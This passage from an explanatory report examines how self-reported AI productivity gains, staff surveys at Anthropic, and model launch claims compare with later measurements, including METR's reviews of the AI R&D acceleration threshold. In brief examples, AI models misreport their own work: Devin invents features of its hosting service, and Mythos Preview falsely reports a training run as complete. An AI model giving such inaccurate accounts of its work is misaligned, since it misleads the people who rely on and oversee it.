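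| What the programmer could report | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the tasks they used to do | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work | 1.41 times | 2.24 times |
| Speed on the tasks they do now | 1.5 times | 3 times |

The programmer in the right-hand column could truthfully say "AI makes me three times as fast" while producing little more than twice the value they would without it. The order of the rows depends on people choosing their tasks well. Someone who overrates AI may spend too long on tasks it does quickly, and the value of their work will then rise by less. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value job that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building a beautiful dashboard for data that nobody needed to look at more than once.

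The survey's answers about value also have problems. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR expected the answers to two of the three questions to match, but they didn't. Respondents' estimate of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to the 1.25 times speedup that programmers in the first trial felt that spring while actually working more slowly. These memories of early 2025 look much like the impressions that the trial had shown to be unreliable, although many respondents probably had work that suited AI better than a huge, mature codebase does.

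METR examined seven people who had claimed a gain in value of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of another two because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of AI agents. A fifth person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed an increase in the amount of output rather than its value. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR couldn't confirm any of the seven claims, though the sample was small and it relied partly on intuition.

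Users' own estimates of the time they save are sometimes lower than estimates made by other methods. In a separate study, METR took 5,305 records of its staff's sessions with Claude Code from January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced programmer would have needed for the same work. For the seven people in the study, the estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the time they had spent. Several of them also estimated their own savings, and every answer was lower than the figure from the records. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them cautious, and the language model probably overestimated how long the work would have taken by hand. METR treats its figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and concluded that about half the supposed time savings came from work they would not otherwise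 have done.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Some researchers count what programmers produce instead of relying on people's impressions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

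Programmers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort at those stages, so work piles up there.

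Programmers who judge AI by how quickly code appears on the screen are judging it at the stage where it helps most. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Neither measure covers software that companies write for themselves, such as Stripe's, and releases can improve without becoming more frequent.

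*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one such company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per programmer within a year. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. The paper attributes a smaller, 1.46-fold increase to AI itself, based on comparing changes in each programmer's output with changes among colleagues in the same month. Two other methods put the average increase after adoption at only 1.14-fold and 1.18-fold, though the paper argues that these understate a benefit that grows with use.

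The programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But part of the burden fell on other people, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues say none of their checks show how much the added code was worth.

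The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Two honest users of the same model can therefore report very different results, which fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, mature projects. Reviewers called Claude Opus 4.5 a big advance in coding when it was released in November 2025, but AI users at the company didn't pull further ahead of their colleagues afterward. This is weak evidence against the reviewers, because few programmers there still worked without AI and the new model may have helped everyone at once.

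Counts of code can support larger claims, but only under stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must then have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line of code is as good as before and the code is no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The GitHub data give a reason to doubt Kwa's assumption, because agents that work alongside a programmer multiplied lines of code by 8.4 (a 741% increase) but raised releases by just 20%. Anthropic's measure is also a count of code, though a stricter one, since it includes only code that became part of the company's codebase.

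### Why the feeling misleads

The simplest reason users misjudge a model's help is that they don't see how the same task would have gone without it. A programmer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the fix would have taken by hand, so they have to guess, and their guess probably depends on what they already believed. In METR's first trial, programmers changed their estimate of how much AI helped by only four percentage points after weeks of evidence to the contrary.

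People may also mistake a real reduction in effort for a saving in time. Some of the programmers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference. Screen recordings show they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. Instead they wrote prompts, waited, checked the results and were idle slightly more often. An hour of that may be less tiring than an hour of programming, and so seem shorter.

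The drawbacks are also harder to notice than the benefits. Programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it, spread over many short intervals. A function that appears in seconds is much more memorable. Some drawbacks never affect the person who gives the testimonial. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests.

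People can misreport even simple facts about their own use of AI. In the first trial, the one programmer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might prevent the slowdown. After the results came out, a second programmer realized they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that person down, and with both programmers counted, the apparent gain fell to roughly zero.

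Users are better at judging which tasks suit a model than how much time it saves them. The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least. TFD found a similar pattern in the second experiment, though partly by choosing a cutoff that brought it out. So if an early tester writes that a new model is three times as fast at fixing bugs but no help with design, the claim that it helps more with bugs than with design is more trustworthy than the "three times".

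## What happened when staff surveys were used to judge a model's abilities?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR later reviewed the argument with access to private material, so outsiders know far more about how this survey worked than about most insider reports.

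Less depended on the results of an earlier, larger survey. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its technical staff how they used its models. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. The estimate of growth relies partly on memory, since staff gave both sets of figures at the same time.

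Anthropic noted that merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code, which roughly fits a 50% gain. But staff also said that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building interactive dashboards. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, that comes to about 16% of all their work, and some of it was probably worth less than what they usually did. Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to clean up its code.

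Anthropic knew that programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, but replied that its own staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of task that slowed those programmers down. That may explain why AI helped Anthropic's staff more, but it doesn't show that they could judge how much it helped. METR's programmers were also free to work without AI, and an error as large as theirs would account for the whole 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The increase in pull requests is a reason to think that Anthropic's staff were more accurate than that.

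In November 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 times among the model's heaviest users and a mean of more than 3 times. The AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread that appears in *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, suspected that these numbers were inflated. But Wijk pointed out that the formal tests were close to their limits, so the card contained very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration of AI research. If staff exaggerate, their answers can't prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

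### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for models that could automate the work of top research teams, including teams that develop AI. The company had checked for this with a set of research tasks. A model that failed them almost certainly couldn't replace a researcher, but passing didn't prove that it could.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing nearly all of its capability tests. In one, the model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. Tests like this are saturated, meaning that recent models do so well that the scores no longer show what they can't do.

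Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reasoned that if the model couldn't do the most junior research job at Anthropic, it couldn't automate research as a whole. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

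METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with this survey. One of the most serious was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have had to choose the same answer. That answer therefore can't distinguish between those two views, and surveying a thousand people instead of 16 would not have changed that. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

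METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their own work, given what its trial had found. It was especially skeptical that they could guess how much more a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and its most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems.

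Anthropic held follow-up conversations only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had misread the question and given a reassuring answer had no chance to correct it. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It found no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

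One of the five never said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," but had still counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR considered this a significant error, but removed the complaint from the second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Nevertheless, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The survey had pointed to the right answer but provided little evidence for it. Evidence from public use arrives only after a release, so it would not have helped Anthropic decide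 whether to release the model, and it doesn't exist for a model the company keeps to itself.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and because the two organizations were still testing the process, it could also veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed a critical review to appear. A veto could in principle hide every unfavorable review, but Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared, as Milgrom's proof about honest sellers requires. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

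### Four times as productive at what?

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, for the system card it published in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't question anyone again, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

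Anthropic had replaced the survey as its main argument with a judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the safety policy, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, so it described some of the model's failures. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial with a series of factual errors, and an employee still found mistakes after twice asking it to check its facts. The model also reported that a training run was complete because it mistook the target for the progress so far.

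These examples are more informative than a count of opinions, because readers can see what went wrong. But Anthropic selected them to show that the model fell short, so readers can't tell how often it made such mistakes or whether it could speed up research despite them.

The card's most striking number was the uplift of about 4 times that technical staff reported. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, so readers couldn't tell what the respondents meant. It distinguished four ideas that people might have in mind, which lead to very different readings of the same number:

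| Notion of uplift | What a person could mean by "4 times" |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking |
| Parallel labor acceleration | AI is as useful as having four times as many employees |
| Current work acceleration | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | AI does three quarters of the work and people do the rest |

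A fourfold serial acceleration is much more valuable than a fourfold parallel one, because four people can't do in a week what one person does in four weeks if each step depends on the one before. Current work acceleration can be high even when AI adds little, since people take on tasks that AI makes quick. The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest measure to interpret. An AI that writes 90% of a company's code doesn't make the company ten times as fast, partly because people spend time working out what to ask for.

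Redwood Research then calculated what a true fourfold serial acceleration would do to AI progress. It assumed that the pace of research depends on how fast people work (L) and how much computing power they have for experiments (C), each measured as a multiple of its old value:

pace of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

If people work four times as fast with the same computing power, then L is 4 and C is 1, so research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributed two thirds of AI progress to research and the remaining third to training models with more computing power, which faster employees don't affect. So the overall pace is

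(2/3 × 2.15) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.75

times what it was before. That isn't far below the doubling that Anthropic's policy counts as dramatic acceleration. By the same formula, an uplift of about 5.3 times would be enough to double the pace.

Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research thought this estimate was far too high if the survey had measured serial acceleration, but it doubted that the survey had. It guessed that the uplift was about 1.55 times, which the formula converts to progress about 1.2 times as fast, and it believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the subject would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Both concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic accepted a large uplift and thought it had only a small effect on the pace,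 while Redwood Research rejected the large uplift.

Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. It wanted the views of employees who understood the differences between the notions of uplift more than it wanted a representative sample. This is sensible, because if respondents interpret a question differently, even a representative sample will mix answers to different questions. The drawback is that people who have thought hard about AI forecasting may also have strong views about how fast AI is improving. Redwood Research also suggested having someone outside the company run the survey, which would at least remove the company's influence over the wording and the choice of respondents.

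### Twelve times as fast, with twice the progress

By October 2026 staff were reporting much larger gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal messaging service, in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

| Date | Who answered | Gain they reported |
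|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 technical staff | 1.5 times (average) |
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| April 2026 | Technical staff, about Mythos Preview | About 4 times (average) |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted in Slack polls | About 12 times (average) |

The models improved greatly over these 14 months, so the upward trend is believable. The size of the increase is much less believable because the questions and respondents changed each time. Employees who were excited about the new model may also have been more likely to vote on Slack.

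METR was then finishing a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its main public measurement was AECI, the score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on this and evidence METR couldn't publish, most of its team judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

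The polls don't contradict METR's estimate, because the polls are about a person's work and the estimate is about the company's models. Suppose an experiment takes two days to write and three days to run. If AI makes the writing 12 times as fast, the experiment takes a little over three days instead of five, so the researcher gets results only 1.6 times as fast. Those results may also show that the idea doesn't work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more of them. That is a benefit, but the company still needs computing power to run the extra experiments.

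Redwood Research's formula gives a rough idea of how different the two numbers can be. It considered exponents for labor between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a big difference:

| True serial acceleration | Pace if the exponent is 0.3 | Pace if it is 0.55 | Pace if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.09 times | 1.18 times | 1.24 times |
| 4 times | 1.34 times | 1.76 times | 2.09 times |
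| 12 times | 1.74 times | 2.95 times | 4.13 times |

With the middle exponent, a true 12-fold uplift would nearly triple the pace of progress, which is at the very top of METR's range. This suggests the staff were exaggerating or meant something less valuable than serial acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the 12 may be about right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made research on algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast, since computing power for training grows no faster than before. If labor and computing power matter equally for that research, the uplift to labor would be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

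Cotra then accounts for diminishing returns, which Redwood Research's formula deliberately leaves out. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Keeping progress at double the old pace therefore requires an uplift that keeps growing, and Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10 times.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the polls just because progress has only doubled. But Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and published it after the poll results were known. Several of its assumptions could reasonably be higher or lower, so the match between 10 and 12 only weakly supports the polls. The calculation also assumes AI caused the whole doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that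 hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks with easily graded results, a qualification AP (2026) left out when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the result extends to more complicated work. The increase was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

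### What METR could see and what it could print

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It held about 15 interviews, examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and saw scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

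METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but the records and the people it interviewed all came from Anthropic. Unlike in an ordinary test of a model, METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR's 80% figure is a subjective judgment based partly on what employees said, and they disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI.

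METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It could also publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

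This reason is plausible, since competitors would find it very valuable to know how a company doubled its pace. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." But it did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing. Even METR found more than one plausible interpretation of much of the redacted evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

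### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Employees probably overestimated their own productivity, but METR thought Anthropic's official statement understated the pace of its research. The company's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July and, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes, disclosed that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

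The report also covered an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. People outside the company could not try Model 2 to find out which score better reflected its abilities.

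METR read a private version of the report that was much less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

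The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading because 2 is the threshold in the company's safety policy, and readers would naturally have assumed that Anthropic was some distance below it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

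Anthropic's later statements moved closer to METR's view. Mowshowitz recalls that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

In the amended filing, Anthropic still did not admit that AI had already doubled the pace. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and expressly not on what it had observed from current ones. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had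 already crossed the threshold.

METR's findings came out on 5 November, between the two versions of the filing, so they may have influenced the change. Anthropic may also have been more careful because of the legal risk of a misleading filing, or it may have had better evidence by then. The public learned of the change almost four months after the date the August report covered.

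## How have claims made at launch fared in later tests?

Outsiders can test most launch claims more easily than Anthropic's statements about the pace of its research. The table lists ten well-known claims that were later tested in some way. The cases from before 2026 show how claims can go wrong, but they involve models that companies have long since replaced.

| Date | Claim | Later test | Result | Main cause of any gap |
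|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers" | Reanalysis of the percentile, 2024 | About the 62nd percentile among first-time takers | Claim broader than the test |
| March 2024 | Cognition: Devin is "the first AI software engineer" | 20 tasks by outside programmers, published January 2025 | 3 successes, 14 failures, 3 unclear | Staged demonstration, and a claim broader than the test |
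| September 2024 | Matt Shumer: Reflection 70B is "the world's top open-source model" | Retests by outsiders and by its makers, within a month | Score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 79.7% to 70.8% in the makers' own retest | Error |
| December 2024 | OpenAI: o3 scores "over 25%" on FrontierMath | Retest of the released model, April 2025 | About 10% | More computing effort, and a different model version |
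| April 2025 | Meta: a version of Llama 4 Maverick has an "ELO of 1417 on LMArena" | Ranking of the released version, the same month | Fell from 2nd place to 32nd | Different model version |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: "gold medal-level performance" at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Google announced the same score two days later) | Official grading of Google's answers; OpenAI published its proofs | Held | None |
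| October 2025 | Kevin Weil of OpenAI: GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" | Check by the keeper of the problem list, within about a day | All ten already had published solutions | Error |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" | UK government tests of its hacking ability, April and May 2026 | Large advance confirmed, but the tests didn't count the flaws | None found |
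| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity | UK government test, December 2026 | Supported | None found |
| November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra is also "Critical" | The same test | Supported | None found |

### When the public gets a different model

Meta's claim about Llama 4 Maverick's score on LMArena was based on a version that Meta didn't release. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had entered a version tuned to please these voters, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version that people could download wrote much plainer answers, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later. Meta's announcement did say that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score, but LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made this clearer.

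On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over a quarter of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, published its own score of about 10% in April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model.

According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that o3 reached the higher score in "aggressive test-time compute settings." This means the score wasn't invented, but OpenAI let the model use a great deal of computing power on each problem to get it. OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The launch data therefore gave a good idea of what customers would get, but people repeated the higher score.

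The released o3 also differed from the December model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version, called the public one "a different model" tuned for chat and product use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Every released size used less computing power than the version the foundation had tested. Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said the company had optimized the public model for speed and everyday use.

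Epoch AI also suggested that the two scores might differ because they came from different problems. Its test used 290, and OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. Luck in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the gap. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 19% and 31% on a random set of 180, while one that can solve 10% would usually score between 6.5% and 13.5% on a set of 290. These ranges don't overlap, though the larger set may have been harder on average.

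OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath was a separate reason for suspicion. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company's funding of the benchmark became public only on the day it announced its record. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that it hadn't communicated this clearly enough. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back.

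A company that has the answers to a test could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI did. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January 2025 that the score was probably legitimate, but that Epoch AI had not yet verified it. The computing power and the change of model are enough to explain why the score fell. The funding still matters because, for the first month or so, readers thought that an outside benchmark had confirmed OpenAI's claim, when OpenAI had run the test itself on problems it owned.

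### A staged demonstration and two errors

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 with videos of it at work. One showed it doing a paid job from Upwork, a site where customers hire freelancers. The next month, the programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the customer's original request. The customer had asked for instructions for running some software on a rented server, but Devin didn't provide any. Some of the bugs it fixed on screen were in files it had written itself. Viewers who didn't look up the job couldn't have known this, and the video looked like a success.

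Three programmers at Answer.AI, a small research company, later spent a month giving Devin real work. It completed three of their 20 tasks. They found the unpredictability worse than the failure rate, because tasks that looked like earlier successes would fail for no obvious reason. In one case Devin spent more than a day attempting something its hosting service didn't support, and made up features of that service.

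Cognition's own test result predicted Devin's later performance much better than its slogan or video did. At launch, Cognition reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark based on real bug reports. When Answer.AI tested Devin on 20 tasks, it succeeded at 15% of them. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. But anyone who relied on the benchmark result rather than the phrase "AI software engineer" would have correctly expected Devin to fail at most real tasks. The 13.86% was still a big advance over the best earlier system, which had resolved 1.96%.

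Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024 and said that it beat the best open models on several benchmarks. Within days, people who downloaded it were getting far lower scores than he had reported. Artificial Analysis found that it did worse on a broad academic exam than Llama 3.1 70B, the free Meta model that Shumer said he had built it on. Shumer first blamed a faulty upload and then apologized.

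In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published the testing code along with new results. A bug had inflated two of the mathematics scores, which fell from 99.2% to about 95% and from 79.7% to 70.8%. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Scale AI, had already questioned the 99.2% score on launch day. He pointed out that more than 1% of that benchmark's official answers were probably wrong, so a model that was simply good at mathematics shouldn't have been able to score above 99%.

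Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had misunderstood the word "open" on a website that collects Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation," and Weil deleted it. Days earlier, Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described a similar find as an impressive literature search.

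Weil's claim was false, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that AI was nowhere near solving such problems. Within three months, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic solved Erdős problem 728. Terence Tao judged that the AI had done this more or less autonomously. Debunking a claim gives readers reason to reject that particular report, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model, or the next one, can do.

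Both errors came to light quickly because outsiders could easily check the claims. Anyone could download Reflection 70B, and Bloom only had to look at the papers. Checking Devin's launch video took a month, and a broader test took most of a year, because few people had access at first and each trial took hours of work.

### Correct scores, doubtful conclusions

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and put this at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, or about the 10th percentile. Newspapers and law professors repeated the percentile far more often than the score.

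The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traces the figure to its likely source, a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. They wrote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile," based on a chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, whose February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

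February is an unusual month to use for comparison, because most people take the bar exam in July and those who fail try again in February. At one February exam in Illinois, 426 of the 710 people were repeat takers. Repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers, so the median score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 was well above the February median but only somewhat above the July one.

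On the July chart, the same score falls at about the 68th percentile. This group still includes some repeat takers. To remove them, Martínez took the average and spread of first-timers' scores from official data, assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, and calculated what share of the curve lay below 298. The answer was about 62%. Martínez then kept only the part of the curve above the passing mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who actually qualify as lawyers:

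| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same throughout the table. Overall, GPT-4 did about as well as the typical person who passes, but it did much worse on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work. OpenAI's statement may have been literally true, since people who take the exam in February are test takers too. But most readers took it to mean that GPT-4 had beaten nine out of ten would-be lawyers, and some surely took it to mean nine out of ten lawyers.

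Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half of the test, and GPT-4 again scored 158 points. Its other 140 points came from essays and are less certain because of problems with how people graded them. If a stricter grader would have given the essays fewer points, the percentiles in the table are too high.

OpenAI's own results gave readers in 2023 a reason to check GPT-4's bar exam score. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 80 percentile points on the bar exam, but by only 40 on the most similar test, the LSAT, which is used for law school admission. Half of the bar exam is essays, yet GPT-4 showed no improvement on the writing section of a graduate admissions test. OpenAI called its percentiles conservative, which would have made checking them seem unnecessary.

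Chan describes an older example of a correct score that misled people. In 2022, Google announced that its model PaLM outperformed all publicly available models on many language tasks. PaLM variants scored 69.6% on one broad academic exam, while OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%. Yet researchers came to think that OpenAI's model was better for most purposes. The average score didn't reflect the abilities that turned out to matter most to users. OpenAI's model was much stronger at coding and mathematics, and it improved when users let it reason step by step, whereas PaLM often got worse.

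In both of these cases, a reader could have relied on the score and ignored the claim made about it. That wouldn't have worked with Reflection 70B, whose scores were also wrong, or with Weil's post, which had no score.

### Claims that held up

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was the minimum score for a gold medal. The official graders marked Google's answers, and the contest's president confirmed the result. OpenAI hired three former medalists to grade its answers, which is weaker evidence. But it also published the proofs for any mathematician to check, and nobody found a mistake that changed the score.

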